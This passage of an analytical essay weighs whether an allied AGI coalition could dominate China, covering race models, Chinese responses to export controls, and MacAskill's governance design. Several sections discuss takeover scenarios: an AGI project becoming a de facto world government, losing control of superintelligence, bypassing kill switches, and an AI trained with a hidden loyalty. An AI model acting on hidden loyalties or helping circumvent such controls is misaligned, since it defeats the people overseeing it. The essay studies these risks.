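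Compute matters most in the three-year takeoff. If China progressed as fast as the coalition but a year behind, it would be two-thirds of the way to superintelligence when the coalition got there, and its AI could help it defend itself. If China moved at half speed, the coalition's lead would grow from one year to four. On Aschenbrenner's figures, a lead of two or three years would give the coalition a military advantage like that in the Gulf War. A four-year lead would also give its factories time to turn new designs into weapons. Allied chip controls could therefore do most to produce a single pole in this case, provided that China could not steal the models. A secure second strike could still protect China from invasion, but the coalition's weapons would be several generations newer.

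The ten-year row looks even better for the coalition if China moves at half speed, but that assumption is much harder to believe. China would need 20 years to make the same progress, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and the United States would have to keep their controls tight throughout while China worked to replace what they refused to sell. With ten years or more, China could probably build more of its own chips, copy released models and modernise its nuclear forces. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues more generally that slow development might allow states and societies to adapt.

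A year's delay would also do little harm to China's economy in a slow takeoff. RAND estimated with a growth model that embracing AI agents could make an economy grow 3.8 percentage points faster. If China adopted them a year late, its economy would be only about 4 percent smaller than otherwise. The coalition could still become dominant over a decade by outgrowing China, but this would depend much more on the coalition's size and on blocking the spread of AI to China than on the original 12-month lead.

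### How smaller countries choose a side

The economic route requires a bloc with more than half of world output, so it matters which side smaller countries join. Kikuchi and Liu (2023) model this choice in *A Game-Theoretic Model of Superpowers Competing for a Sphere of Influence*. Two superpowers sit at opposite ends of a line that represents political systems or values, with small countries in between. Each superpower can offer a "club good" that all members of its bloc can use and outsiders cannot, such as the World Bank or China's Belt and Road projects.

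A small country that joins a club gains *g*(1 − *d*), where *d* is its distance from the club good and *g* measures how much it depends on the superpower. It also pays a share of the cost, and that share falls as more countries join. The established superpower moves first and the rising one second. Each superpower would rather place the club good at home, but it can attract more members by moving it toward the middle, that is, by offering terms that suit others better.

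As dependence rises, the world goes through three phases:

- **No hegemon.** When *g* is low, too few countries want to join and nobody forms a club.
- **One hegemon.** At a middle level, the established power forms a large club and keeps the rising power from forming one.
- **Two hegemons.** When *g* is high, each superpower has a club of the same size.

A small example illustrates the middle phase. Three countries stand at ¼, ½ and ¾, and *g* is 0.5. If the established power keeps its club good at home, no country joins. If it moves the good to ¼, all three join, but the rising power can then take them all by setting up at ½. So the established power moves the good to ½ itself, and the rising power gives up. The established power stays the only hegemon by making concessions before the rising power can offer better ones.

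When countries depend heavily on both superpowers, concessions no longer work. Each country gains so much from a nearby club that it will join one even if fewer members share the cost, and the rising power can attract half the world. Kikuchi and Liu find that this change comes suddenly, after a tiny increase in dependence. They also find that when countries depend much more on one superpower than on the other, the favoured superpower gets almost everyone without making concessions, but two clubs form if the difference is small.

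The model was applied to 145 countries from 2006 to 2019, with democracy scores measuring position and trade measuring dependence. In the version that counts each country's trade with the United States and China, China's club had more members than America's by 2017, but its members had much smaller economies. In both versions, simulations based on GDP projections ended with two clubs in 2100.

The model suggests that better American AI would help produce a single bloc only if it made countries much more dependent on the United States than on China. If both sides' AI became indispensable, two blocs would be more likely. The American lead would therefore matter less if Chinese AI were good enough for most purposes. Washington might also have to offer partners more than the right to buy American AI, such as a say in how it develops, before Beijing made a better offer.

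The model is an imperfect match for AI coalitions. It lets countries belong to only one club at a time, but Kazakhstan has joined both Pax Silica and China's AI organization. Kikuchi and Liu note that the established power would lose its first-mover advantage if countries could join both clubs. Chips are not club goods because a chip sold to one country is unavailable to another, and China's open-weight models are not club goods because nobody can keep outsiders from downloading them. Small countries in the model can only accept or refuse what the superpowers offer, but the Netherlands can bargain with its control of lithography machines.

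"One hegemon" in this model also means something weaker than a single pole. The losing superpower has no followers, but it keeps its economy and weapons. If every other country joined the American club, China would be isolated but could still refuse to do what the club wanted.

### Could the first AGI project become a world government?

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI might become a de facto world government without anyone planning it. Someone has to decide which instructions the AI follows when they conflict or need changing, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If the AI obeyed, the board would also control any systems the AI built. After a large enough intelligence explosion, those systems might be able to automate almost the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone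 else from building superintelligence. Whoever controlled the project would then decide what happened to the rest of the world, at least for a time, even if they chose to give that power back.

Forethought calls this list speculative. The argument depends on the developers being able to make the AI obey and on no other government intervening quickly. Forethought also describes other possible outcomes, including one in which competitors soon catch up and existing governments handle AGI without much difficulty.

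Forethought considers a private company the least likely to end up governing the world, because the company's own government has much more force and could take it over. If a single government ran the project, other countries could threaten war or withhold parts for chipmaking until it shared the model weights. A coalition would have the main chip suppliers on its side, but China would still have its army and nuclear weapons, so unipolarity would still depend on whether superintelligence could defeat them. Forethought describes its recommendations as weakly held and was not planning to pursue this line of research when it published the note in January 2026.

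### Has anyone estimated the odds?

No one appears to have published a probability that a coalition of allies would become the world's only pole. Forethought calls it plausible that the leading AI country could rise above half of world output, but is unsure whether diffusion would stop an American-led bloc from reaching 90 percent. *Against racing to AGI* describes a decisive advantage as less likely than supporters of racing believe, but gives no probability. Sytsma's percentages come closest, but they are shares of model runs, with inputs he chose to cover a wide range of possibilities. His model also defines dominance as a hundredfold difference in income between two economies without allies or armies.

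A useful estimate of the chance of unipolarity would have to cover four steps. The coalition would have to form, keep a lead of a given length until AGI arrived, go through a takeoff short enough or hold its controls long enough for that lead to matter, and then overcome or outgrow a nuclear power. If each step had a 50 percent chance given the earlier ones, the chance of all four would be about 6 percent. If each had a 90 percent chance, it would be about 66 percent. Forecasters would also need to agree on what counts as unipolarity. One test is whether China could still, ten years after AGI, train a frontier model that the coalition had told it not to train.

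## Would China race harder in response?

China would probably respond to an allied coalition in ways that reduced the coalition's lead. It is much less certain to start a crash programme to build superintelligence, the response that would do most to entrench a two-sided race. Since the United States restricted chip exports in October 2022, China has spent more on its own chip industry and used its control of minerals against the countries that restrict it, but several of its largest programmes began years before the restrictions.

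### How a defensive project can look like a threat

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that a security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Advanced AI may meet both conditions. A model that finds flaws in software can help a government repair its own networks or break into another country's. AI is also harder to count than missiles, as Matthew Rendall, Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Leonard Dung point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Tests of what AI can do are imprecise, so Washington and Beijing could look at the same models and disagree about who is ahead, and each might then prepare for the worst.

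Supporters of a coalition have also described aims that would alarm Beijing, such as Amodei's "eternal 1991". Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that such statements give Chinese and Russian leaders clear reason to fear for their security. They add that Chinese strategists think stability depends on each side remaining vulnerable to the other. A coalition that made itself invulnerable would end that stability even if it had no plan to attack.

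Including allies could either weaken or strengthen China's motive to race. If partner governments had a real vote, they might restrain the United States, which would reassure Beijing a little. But Japan and South Korea are China's neighbours, both host American troops, and the project would need chips from Taiwan, so Chinese leaders might see the coalition as an attempt to encircle them.

A race could then start even if neither side wanted one. If the allies pooled their chips because they feared falling behind, China might merge its own developers because it feared the allies. The coalition's supporters could then point to the Chinese merger as proof that they were right, and both projects might drop precautions that slow them down.

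### What China could do

China could respond by merging its own AI developers. By the formula for pooled compute, a merger that doubled its largest training run would gain it about five months. In their note for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson think China might merge its developers faster and more efficiently than the West. But, like the allies, China would lose competition between developers. DeepSeek grew out of a private hedge fund, and officials choosing a national champion might never have picked it.

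China could also steal the weights. A single project has fewer security systems to defend than five companies and can draw on the government's best protection, so theft should be harder. But Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to face earlier and more serious attacks, perhaps before its defences are ready. A very large project would also have more people and buildings for spies to target. Hadshar and Davidson conclude that merging would do more to keep weights away from criminals and weaker states than from China, which has the resources and the motive to keep trying.

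Today's AI companies have weak security. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, puts them at level two or three on a five-level scale, where level five can stop the highest-priority operations of the best-resourced states. *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory, and it quotes a researcher whose colleagues joked that they worked at "the leading Chinese AI lab". These claims are weaker evidence because they rest mostly on interviews with unnamed insiders and come from a report that argues for secure government facilities. Some thefts are documented, though, including one by a former Google engineer who passed AI trade secrets to Chinese firms.

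China would still need chips to run a stolen model. With about a seventh of America's computing power, it could run about a seventh as many copies if both countries used the same share of their chips. Theft could therefore erase the coalition's lead in model quality, but the coalition would still be able to run more copies.

If China could not steal the work, it might try to stop it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe a system of deterrence based on this possibility, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A government that saw a rival bidding for dominance would covertly sabotage the rival's training runs, then openly attack its computers, and as a last resort bomb its data centres. They expect the fear of such attacks to keep every major power from bidding for dominance.

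Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that this system would be stable for long. Developers will use AI to find and repair their own security flaws, so hacking may stop working. That would leave only the threat of missiles, which a government might fire at the wrong data centre because of faulty intelligence. Algorithms would also keep improving after an attack, and developers might eventually not need enormous data centres. The system also works only if every government involved knows it exists and believes the threats.

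A pooled project would be an easier target than several companies. Katzke and Futerman note that the strict security needed to prevent theft concentrates the work, which makes a single military strike more damaging. They think an attacker might expect to contain a limited strike with conventional or cyber weapons, and they cite a war game in which countries that were behind regularly attacked the leader, though players in a war game don't face the real consequences. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine either country going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless, and they suspect that many leaders would dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. They think this could change if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might take a similar risk to avoid permanent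 subordination.

Finally, China could restrict the coalition's supplies. It could withhold rare earths and other minerals, or blockade Taiwan and cut off the coalition's chips. A blockade would hurt China too, since its economy depends more on imported chips than America's does. But export controls have already cut Chinese companies off from TSMC's most advanced production, so a blockade would set back China's AI development less than it otherwise would, and each new restriction reduces that loss a little further.

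### Hadshar and Davidson's case against merging

Hadshar and Davidson's note is the most careful published attempt to weigh these effects, though they call it rough. They compare the extra time to pause that a longer lead would allow with China's response, slow bureaucracy and the political difficulty of pausing. If the government created the project to beat China, its leaders would find it hard to justify a pause even with a longer lead.

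They also doubt that rivalry between Western companies is as harmful as it seems. Companies compete on safety as well as speed, and regulators can restrain the worst behaviour, so merging the companies would reduce the danger less than you might expect from the number of competitors.

Their largest worry is the power a single project would have. Nobody else in the West would have both the expertise and the motive to expose its abuses. No competitor would force it to sell its best systems widely and cheaply, and it would work more closely with the president. Letting many companies adapt the project's model and sell access would help, but officials could cancel this arrangement once they no longer needed it, whereas competition doesn't depend on anyone's promise in the same way.

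Their best guess, held with little confidence, is that merging would be bad on balance because of this concentration of power. They put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, lower than many researchers do. A reader who thinks AI takeover is much more likely could agree with them about the effects of merging and still reach a different conclusion.

They say what would change their minds:

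- Only a single project could protect its weights.
- Regulation could not restrain the Western companies.
- China lacked the chips to speed up.
- Someone designed safeguards against a coup that a powerful project could not ignore.
- The dangers of AI takeover or of spreading weapons outweighed the dangers of concentrated power.
- Merging turned out to be inevitable.

The case for merging has strengthened since 2024 because China's shortage of memory and processors limits how far it could speed up before about 2028, which makes a matching Chinese project look less dangerous. Merging into a single project is probably not inevitable, though. Expensive training runs favour fewer projects, but if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of training it, two projects can both make money.

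They also think the quality of a project matters more than the number of projects. A badly run monopoly could be much worse than five regulated companies, though a well-designed one could be better than five reckless companies. Designing a good monopoly and regulating companies well both depend on a competent US government, so probably either both options are available or neither is.

### A longer lead, but sooner

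Suppose that, without pooling, the coalition's members would reach a dangerous level of AI in 48 months and China would reach it seven months later. Pooling gets the coalition there eight months sooner. China responds by roughly doubling its largest training run, which gets it there five months sooner.

| | Without pooling | With pooling |
|---|---|---|
| The West reaches the dangerous level | Month 48 | Month 40 |
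| China reaches it | Month 55 | Month 50 |
| Western lead | 7 months | 10 months |

The coalition's lead grows by three months, and the danger arrives eight months sooner. The coalition could return to the original date by pausing for eight months at month 40, but its lead would then be only two months. China now arrives at month 50 instead of month 55, however the coalition uses its time.

Pooling therefore gives the coalition three more months with the dangerous system before China has it, but eight fewer months to prepare before the system exists. This is a good trade if each month with the system is worth more than about 2.7 months without it. Some safety researchers would think it is, because they can test alignment methods properly only on very capable models and could use those models as research assistants. Legislatures and treaty negotiators would disagree, because their work takes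 about as long with the system as without it.

The result depends on how China responds. If China also gained eight months, the lead would stay at seven months, and the coalition would have lost eight months of preparation without extending its lead. If China gained nothing, the lead would grow to 15 months, and the coalition could pause for eight months and still be seven months ahead.

### What a race model implies about fewer teams

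Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each of *n* teams has a skill level between 0 and *μ* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The chance of avoiding disaster equals the winner's safety level.

A team gets 1 if it wins without a disaster, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team wins safely. The letter *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. If no team knows its own skill or anyone else's, every team settles on

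*s* = *μ* / (*ne*)

up to a maximum of 1. With *μ* and *e* both equal to 1, six teams choose a safety level of one-sixth and two teams choose one-half. If the six are five American companies and one Chinese project, merging the five raises the chance of avoiding disaster from 17 to 50 percent.

The model overstates the gain from a coalition because it assumes that every pair of teams is equally hostile. OpenAI would presumably rather lose to Google than to the Chinese state, so a merger would remove the less hostile rivalries and leave the most hostile one. If the merger also made the remaining two teams three times as hostile to each other, there would be no gain.

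When the teams can see each other's skill, the number of teams matters only through the leader's margin. The leader chooses

*s* = Δ / *e*

where Δ is its lead over the second team, again up to a maximum of 1. The enmity that counts here is the follower's. The leader must cut its precautions just enough that the follower would rather lose safely than overtake by being more reckless still. A follower that dreads losing will take bigger risks to win, so the leader has to take bigger risks too.

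To apply this formula to the worked example, suppose that abandoning all precautions would save a developer 12 months. A seven-month lead is then 0.58 units of skill, and if China's enmity is 0.7, the leader's safety level is 0.83. Pooling lengthens the lead to ten months, or 0.83 units. But if the coalition also frightens Beijing enough to raise enmity to 1, the safety level is still 0.83, so the extra three months make the coalition no safer.

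The model leaves out theft, sabotage and diplomacy, and nobody knows how to measure enmity between governments. But it explains why a threatening coalition could waste its advantage. Promises not to use superintelligence against China would make both the coalition and China safer, if Beijing believed them.

### Do both sides gain from holding back?

Katzke and Futerman accept the assumptions of people who want to race, then argue that those assumptions make racing a mistake. They assume that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act mainly to survive.

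If that is true, a rival must treat the project as a threat to its existence. On this argument, there are only three ways to avoid a serious risk of war. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing and there would be no need to beat it. The leader might keep its progress secret, but a project that needs enormous data centres and power supplies is hard to hide. Or the rival might think it could win, which requires a close race with no time for safety. Also, if China can steal the work, the project gains no lasting lead, and if it cannot, it has more reason to attack.

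A state that survived this stage could still lose control of the AI it had built. A superintelligence would have to improve very quickly to overpower every rival before they could respond, and the faster it improved, the less time there would be to develop ways of controlling it. If the state did keep control, the few people commanding the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over its rivals.

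Katzke and Futerman conclude that the situation is a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion by changing the payoffs step by step. The table shows one government's payoff in each case and how likely its rival must be to hold back before that government should hold back too.

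| Whose payoffs | Both hold back | Race alone | Both race | Left behind | Hold back if the rival's chance of doing so is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe them | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 | Never |
| After adding the dangers of racing and doubts about dominance | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Never (a tie at 100%) |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 33% |
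| Katzke and Futerman | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 11% |

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's argument depends only on the order of the payoffs, so the percentages are illustrations. The argument is weakest in its case for restraint, because doubts about racing do not by themselves make restraint the better choice. They reach that conclusion only by raising the value of mutual restraint in the table from 3 to 5, on the grounds that cooperation would also reduce the other risks. A government that expected little from cooperation could accept everything they say about the dangers of racing and still race.

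*The Hopium Wars*, Tegmark's attack on Amodei's strategy, depends on the stronger claim that a Western entente would almost certainly lead China to adopt the same strategy and both sides to neglect safety. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race because everyone, including the winner, loses if either side builds an AI it cannot control. He believes developers are much closer to building AGI than to controlling it.

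Tegmark proposes that the United States and China each set safety standards for their own AI companies, as they already do for medicines and aircraft. Developers could build "tool AI", systems that people can control and use for particular purposes, as fast as they liked, but could not build AGI until they had shown quantitatively that it was safe. He argues that each government would set these standards out of self-interest, because neither wants a domestic company to overthrow it.

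If control is as hard as Tegmark says, winning is worthless and both governments should see this. If a coalition had a good chance of controlling its AI, it might accept some risk to prevent a permanent dictatorship. A commenter on the essay calls this trade-off the central disagreement, saying that people who fear loss of control more than lasting authoritarian rule tend to oppose the entente, while those with the opposite fear support it. China and the coalition could also disagree about how hard control is, and a race can continue if only one of them is confident.

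### If China races anyway

The usual reply to these arguments is that China will build superintelligence whatever the allies do, so restraint would only let China win. Katzke and Futerman give an example in which this reasoning works. Suppose the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China builds one if it holds back, and considers these outcomes equally bad. Then it should go ahead. But if the chance of China building one were 5 percent, it should stop, so the decision depends heavily on what China intends and on whether American actions change those intentions.

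Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rival is not certain to race, and they take no position on what to do if it were. Racing gives the other side a reason to race, and a country that holds back can still use deterrence or negotiation. In 2025 they argued that no AGI race was under way, because governments invested little in frontier AI, researchers moved between countries, and developers published many of their best models. Some of these signs have weakened now that the US has restricted foreign access to leading models and China has considered doing the same.

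Rendall and his co-authors still found no clear evidence in 2026 that China was racing to superintelligence. They noted that the US government was not behaving consistently either, since it had let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China. They worried that American talk of a race could provoke a real one.

The evidence of Chinese intentions is mixed. *Panda vs. Eagle*, a 2024 newsletter article that argues for cooperation, names Zhu Songchun, who runs a state-backed AGI programme, and Yin Hejun, the science minister, as leading opponents of restraint. It places Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner whom Xi has praised, and Xue Lan, who heads the government's expert committee on AI governance, on the other side. In 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba said his company was working toward artificial superintelligence. *America's Superintelligence Project* treats about a quarter of a trillion dollars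 in announced Chinese infrastructure spending, adjusted for lower Chinese prices, as a possible first move toward a national project. But ordinary cloud services also need data centres, so the spending alone does not show its purpose.

Even if China did race, the coalition would have another reason not to keep its safety research secret. Rendall and his co-authors recall that the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because an accidental Soviet launch would have harmed Americans too. The allies could share methods for controlling AI for the same reason, though some of these might also make Chinese models more useful.

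### What China did after October 2022

No joint AI project has existed for China to respond to. The evidence since October 2022 comes from China's responses to export controls, so it is a better guide to how Beijing would respond to tighter controls than to how it would respond to a merged laboratory.

China's state funding for chips is the clearest case of a policy that predates the controls. China set up a national chip fund in 2014 with about 139 billion yuan, set targets for producing more components at home in its 2015 *Made in China 2025* plan, and added a second fund of 204 billion yuan in 2019. A third fund followed in May 2024, a year and a half after the controls, with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), slightly more than the first two combined. Beijing would very probably have created a third fund anyway, but its size and timing suggest that allied pressure made it larger.

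Lithography has a similar history. Chinese engineers were working on their own machines well before 2022, and the Netherlands, under American pressure, has kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a secret government programme, about six years old, had built a prototype in Shenzhen with the help of former ASML engineers. The prototype could produce the extreme ultraviolet light these machines use, but had not yet made working chips. The programme's age suggests that the restrictions of 2018 and 2019, rather than those of October 2022, helped prompt it. SMIC's 7-nanometre chips also predate the October 2022 restrictions, since analysts found some on sale that July.

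The later controls seem to have changed the behaviour of Chinese companies more than the goals of the state. Chinese chipmakers had preferred foreign equipment because it worked better. They bought all they could before new rules took effect, and China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 percent in 2022 to about half in early 2024. At the end of 2025, Reuters reported that officials were requiring chipmakers to use Chinese equipment for at least half of any new capacity. The American and allied controls had given Chinese toolmakers customers that the Chinese government had struggled to find for them.

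Mineral controls are easier to connect with foreign pressure because of their timing.

| Chinese measure | What came just before |
|---|---|
| Export licences for gallium and germanium, July 2023 | The Netherlands published new limits on chipmaking machines three days earlier |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, December 2024 | Washington restricted high-bandwidth memory and more Chinese firms the day before |
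| Export licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | Trump announced sweeping tariffs two days earlier |
| Much wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Washington extended its trade blacklist to subsidiaries of listed firms ten days earlier |

The April 2025 measure was mainly a response to tariffs, so a coalition that avoided a trade war might not have faced it. The other three followed technology restrictions so closely that coincidence is unlikely. But China had prepared in advance to use its minerals as leverage. Rare-earth shipments to Japan stopped during a territorial dispute in 2010, and a Chinese law that took effect in December 2020 gave the government broad power over exports. Foreign pressure seems to explain when China imposed the measures, which its earlier planning had made possible.

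These measures also work against individual allies. In the autumn of 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, and China blocked exports from the company's Chinese factory. The chips were cheap, simple and unrelated to AI, but European carmakers warned within weeks that they might have to stop production.

The United States has given way as well. It reversed course on Nvidia's H20 chip three months after the rare-earth licences began, and Lutnick tied the reversal to Chinese shipments of materials. In November 2025 Washington suspended its rule on subsidiaries and Beijing suspended its October controls, both for a year. In both cases China obtained relief without catching up in chips or building superintelligence. A coalition that relied on denial would need enough stockpiles and alternative suppliers to keep its factories running, or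 Beijing could weaken the controls by pressing whichever member ran short first.

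## Who would hold power inside the coalition, and would it stay together?

Members with more power in the coalition would value their place in it more, which would give them more reason to resist Chinese pressure. In the most detailed design for an allied project, the United States would make most decisions alone and its partners could block a few of the largest. They could probably defend that veto while the United States still needed their chips, but much less easily once the project had built AGI.

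### MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI"

Forethought published William MacAskill's design in January 2026. MacAskill calls it work in progress, expects many of the details to be wrong and does not plan to take it further. He has become more hesitant about such projects since he first wrote it. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that commercial incentives would lead companies to make AI safe. He published the details because some event might suddenly make governments want a joint project.

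The United States would have eight fellow founders. Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand already share intelligence with it in the Five Eyes group, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany are essential to the chip supply chain. MacAskill keeps Taiwan out of this group to make China more likely to join. Taiwan could still buy a share as "Chinese Taipei", the name it uses at the World Trade Organization, perhaps at a lower price in return for its chip factories.

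Votes would follow ownership. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15 percent. Another 10 percent would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that have not trained very large models without permission or attacked members. Other governments, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23 percent in stages, but companies and individuals would receive profits without votes.

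Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP outside the project, about fifty times the compute that Belfield attributes to GPT-4. The project could approve exceptions if it could check that the developer was not giving the model the ability to automate much AI research. In the same series, Forethought argues that an international project should restrict only the most dangerous abilities, above all AI research, and encourage useful ones such as forecasting. This would give companies less reason to oppose the project. But developers would have to make a model that is good at forecasting and bad at AI research, and Forethought is not sure they can.

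The project would hire one or more existing companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise run. Under the formula for pooled compute, AGI would then arrive 8 to 17 months sooner. MacAskill accepts the earlier date because a project that far ahead could pause later, when AI could help with the safety research.

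### Counting the votes

With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could pass ordinary decisions alone and block any others. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the support of six of the nine founders. In MacAskill's main proposal, these include the basic rules for how the AI should behave, the deployment of models and the release of their weights. His draft treaty adds others, such as choosing the company and amending or enforcing the treaty.

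Suppose the United States and five allies want to publish a model's weights, which requires a two-thirds vote. If the eight allied founders hold equal shares, each has a little under 2 percent of the vote. The six countries together have about 61 percent, so they need more than five points from other governments. All nine founders have 67 percent, a third of a point more than they need. Nine countries could therefore overrule the rest of the world, which MacAskill concedes is unjust to most of the world's people.

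These totals change if the count leaves out shares that carry no vote:

| Shares in the count | US | All nine founders | Does the US alone have two-thirds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 52% | 67% | No |
| All except the half of the 23 percent that companies have bought | 59% | 76% | No |
| All except the whole 23 percent, which companies have bought | 68% | 87% | Yes |
| Only the founders' shares | 78% | 100% | Yes |

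MacAskill does not explain whether shares whose owners cannot vote still count toward the total. His summary gives the United States 52 percent of the votes, which suggests that they do. A company's share would then always count as a vote against, and the founders would need near unanimity or help from other governments to reach two-thirds. If those shares are excluded instead, the United States has two-thirds of the votes by itself once companies own 22 of the 23 percentage points for sale. It would also have two-thirds at the start, before anyone had bought any of the 23 percent.

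It is also unclear whether countries in good standing could vote with their 10 percent of shares. Board seats go to countries that have made more than 1 percent of the investment, but these countries would receive their shares as a benefit. Half of the 10 percent would be split equally and half by population, so even India would get only about 1 percent of all shares. If none of these countries could vote, the United States would hold two-thirds of the votes when companies owned 12 percent of all shares.

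Only the founders' rule would then restrain Washington, but the draft treaty omits it and requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. If governments signed that text and companies bought most of the open shares, the United States might be able to amend the treaty alone. The omission is probably an oversight in a rough draft, but allied negotiators would gain more from adding the rule than from winning a few more percentage points of equity.

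Neither list of major decisions mentions pausing a training run or using a finished model inside the project to do AI research. The draft treaty does call for a responsible scaling policy, which would set safety conditions for building stronger AI and need approval by two-thirds of the votes. A strict policy could cover both decisions, but if the policy were vague, the United States would be able to set the pace of an intelligence explosion by itself.

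### If the United States tried to take over

If the project built human-level AI and an American president decided to run it without the partners, the other members would not have enough votes to enforce the treaty, because enforcement is a major decision and they hold at most 48 percent of the votes. MacAskill therefore adds physical safeguards.

Half of the project's chips would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The switches would be least reliable at the American sites. If a switch waits for a signal from abroad, engineers could disconnect it as soon as soldiers had secured the building. A better switch would stop the chips unless the founders renewed their permission every few days, so cutting the line would shut them down. It is unclear whether such a switch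 would withstand months of attempts to bypass it by a government that held the chips. A hacker who broke into any one of nine governments might also be able to use the switches to stop the whole project.

MacAskill suspects that Washington would refuse the switches. In the footnotes to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, he offers a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. This would be physically possible if the chips were on their owner's territory, because nobody could easily stop the Dutch government from destroying chips in the Netherlands. But the United States would keep its half, and by the formula, losing the other half would set the project back about five months, which is most of the present American lead over China. This might deter a president who was worried about Beijing, but one who was several years ahead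 might accept the loss.

MacAskill would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that at least six of the nine would have to combine their parts to decrypt them. He suggests using Shamir's Secret Sharing. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three governments should be able to recover it. Someone draws the line *y* = 7 + 3*x* and gives each government one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two governments can draw the line through their points and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. A government with a single point can draw a line from it to any number on the axis, so it cannot tell which number is the secret. For six founders out of nine, the line is replaced by a curve that takes six points to determine.

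The method would protect a stored model well, because a thief would have to steal the parts held by six governments. The United States would also have to trust its allies, since six of them could put the weights together without the American part. But the project has to decrypt the weights whenever it runs the model or trains it further, and whoever controls the machines may then be able to copy them from the chips' memory. During an intelligence explosion the model would be working almost all the time, and much of that work would happen on American soil.

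The AI's own behaviour might be a better safeguard. MacAskill wants the founders to agree on rules that prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. If the AI were successfully trained to follow those rules, it would refuse to help with a takeover wherever its chips were. But the allies would need a way to check that the company had not trained in a hidden loyalty, and an American team that had copied the weights could try to retrain it to comply.

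The allies could also stop selling chipmaking machines and memory. This would hurt, but the project's installed chips would keep running, and the shortage might take a year or more to matter. If takeoff lasted only a few months, it would come too late. The same problem affects MacAskill's plan to make the arrangement temporary, with new terms due five years after AGI or in 2045, whichever comes sooner. Forethought argues that governments would design better institutions with AGI's help, but by then the allies would be renegotiating with a partner that might no longer need anything from them.

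### Is a coalition safer from dictatorship?

MacAskill accepts the complexity of a coalition mainly because he fears what one government might do with superintelligence. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, he says any single democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian, but a coalition of several is unlikely to do so as a whole. Each member would also demand checks on the others for fear of losing power to them.

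Some rough arithmetic supports him. Suppose each of the nine founders has a one in ten chance of turning authoritarian during the critical years, and that these chances are independent. If the United States ran the project alone, the risk would be 10 percent. In the coalition, authoritarian governments could carry a major decision only if the United States and at least five allies all turned, and the chance of that is about 1 in 23,000.

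This is far too optimistic. The chances are not independent, since a financial crisis or a political movement can spread through several democracies at once. More importantly, an authoritarian American government would not need anyone's vote if it could seize the data centres. If the safeguards had a 50 percent chance of stopping it, the risk would fall from 10 percent to 5. The benefit of a coalition with one dominant member therefore depends much more on locks, chips and the AI's training than on how many democracies belong to it.

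Forethought uses a survey to argue for limiting the coalition to democracies. In 24 countries, 64 percent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. Only 31 percent agreed in the countries most likely to join the project, though that is still a large minority. Forethought also wants to fix each country's voting power in advance, because under one person, one vote, a government might use AGI to rapidly add digital citizens and take control.

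Adding members makes the project's secrets harder to keep. If China had an independent 5 percent chance of penetrating each founder's part of the project, the chance of at least one breach would rise from 5 percent with one government to 37 percent with nine. Splitting the weights among members removes much of this risk for stored models. It doesn't protect research methods, which staff have to know to do their work and which would help China train a similar model.

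More members would also make decisions slower. Every model release would need agreement from six governments, and companies now release new models every few months. MacAskill avoids most of the delay by leaving everyday decisions to the United States, but this also leaves the partners with little protection. Giving them control of everyday decisions would make an American takeover less likely, but the project might lose its lead. Hadshar and Davidson's worry about a single powerful project would apply to either version, because the founders would have banned all serious competitors.

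### Why would anyone join?

MacAskill thinks the largest training run will cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and he doubts that one country could easily find the money. Under his plan, each founder would invest in proportion to its equity. If the countries in good standing paid nothing for their 10 percent, the United States would pay about $580 billion of a $1 trillion run, the other founders about $170 billion, and the buyers of the open shares about $250 billion. The United States would save a lot, but private investors could supply most of that money and would not ask for a veto, so the allies' money is a fairly weak reason for Washington to share control.

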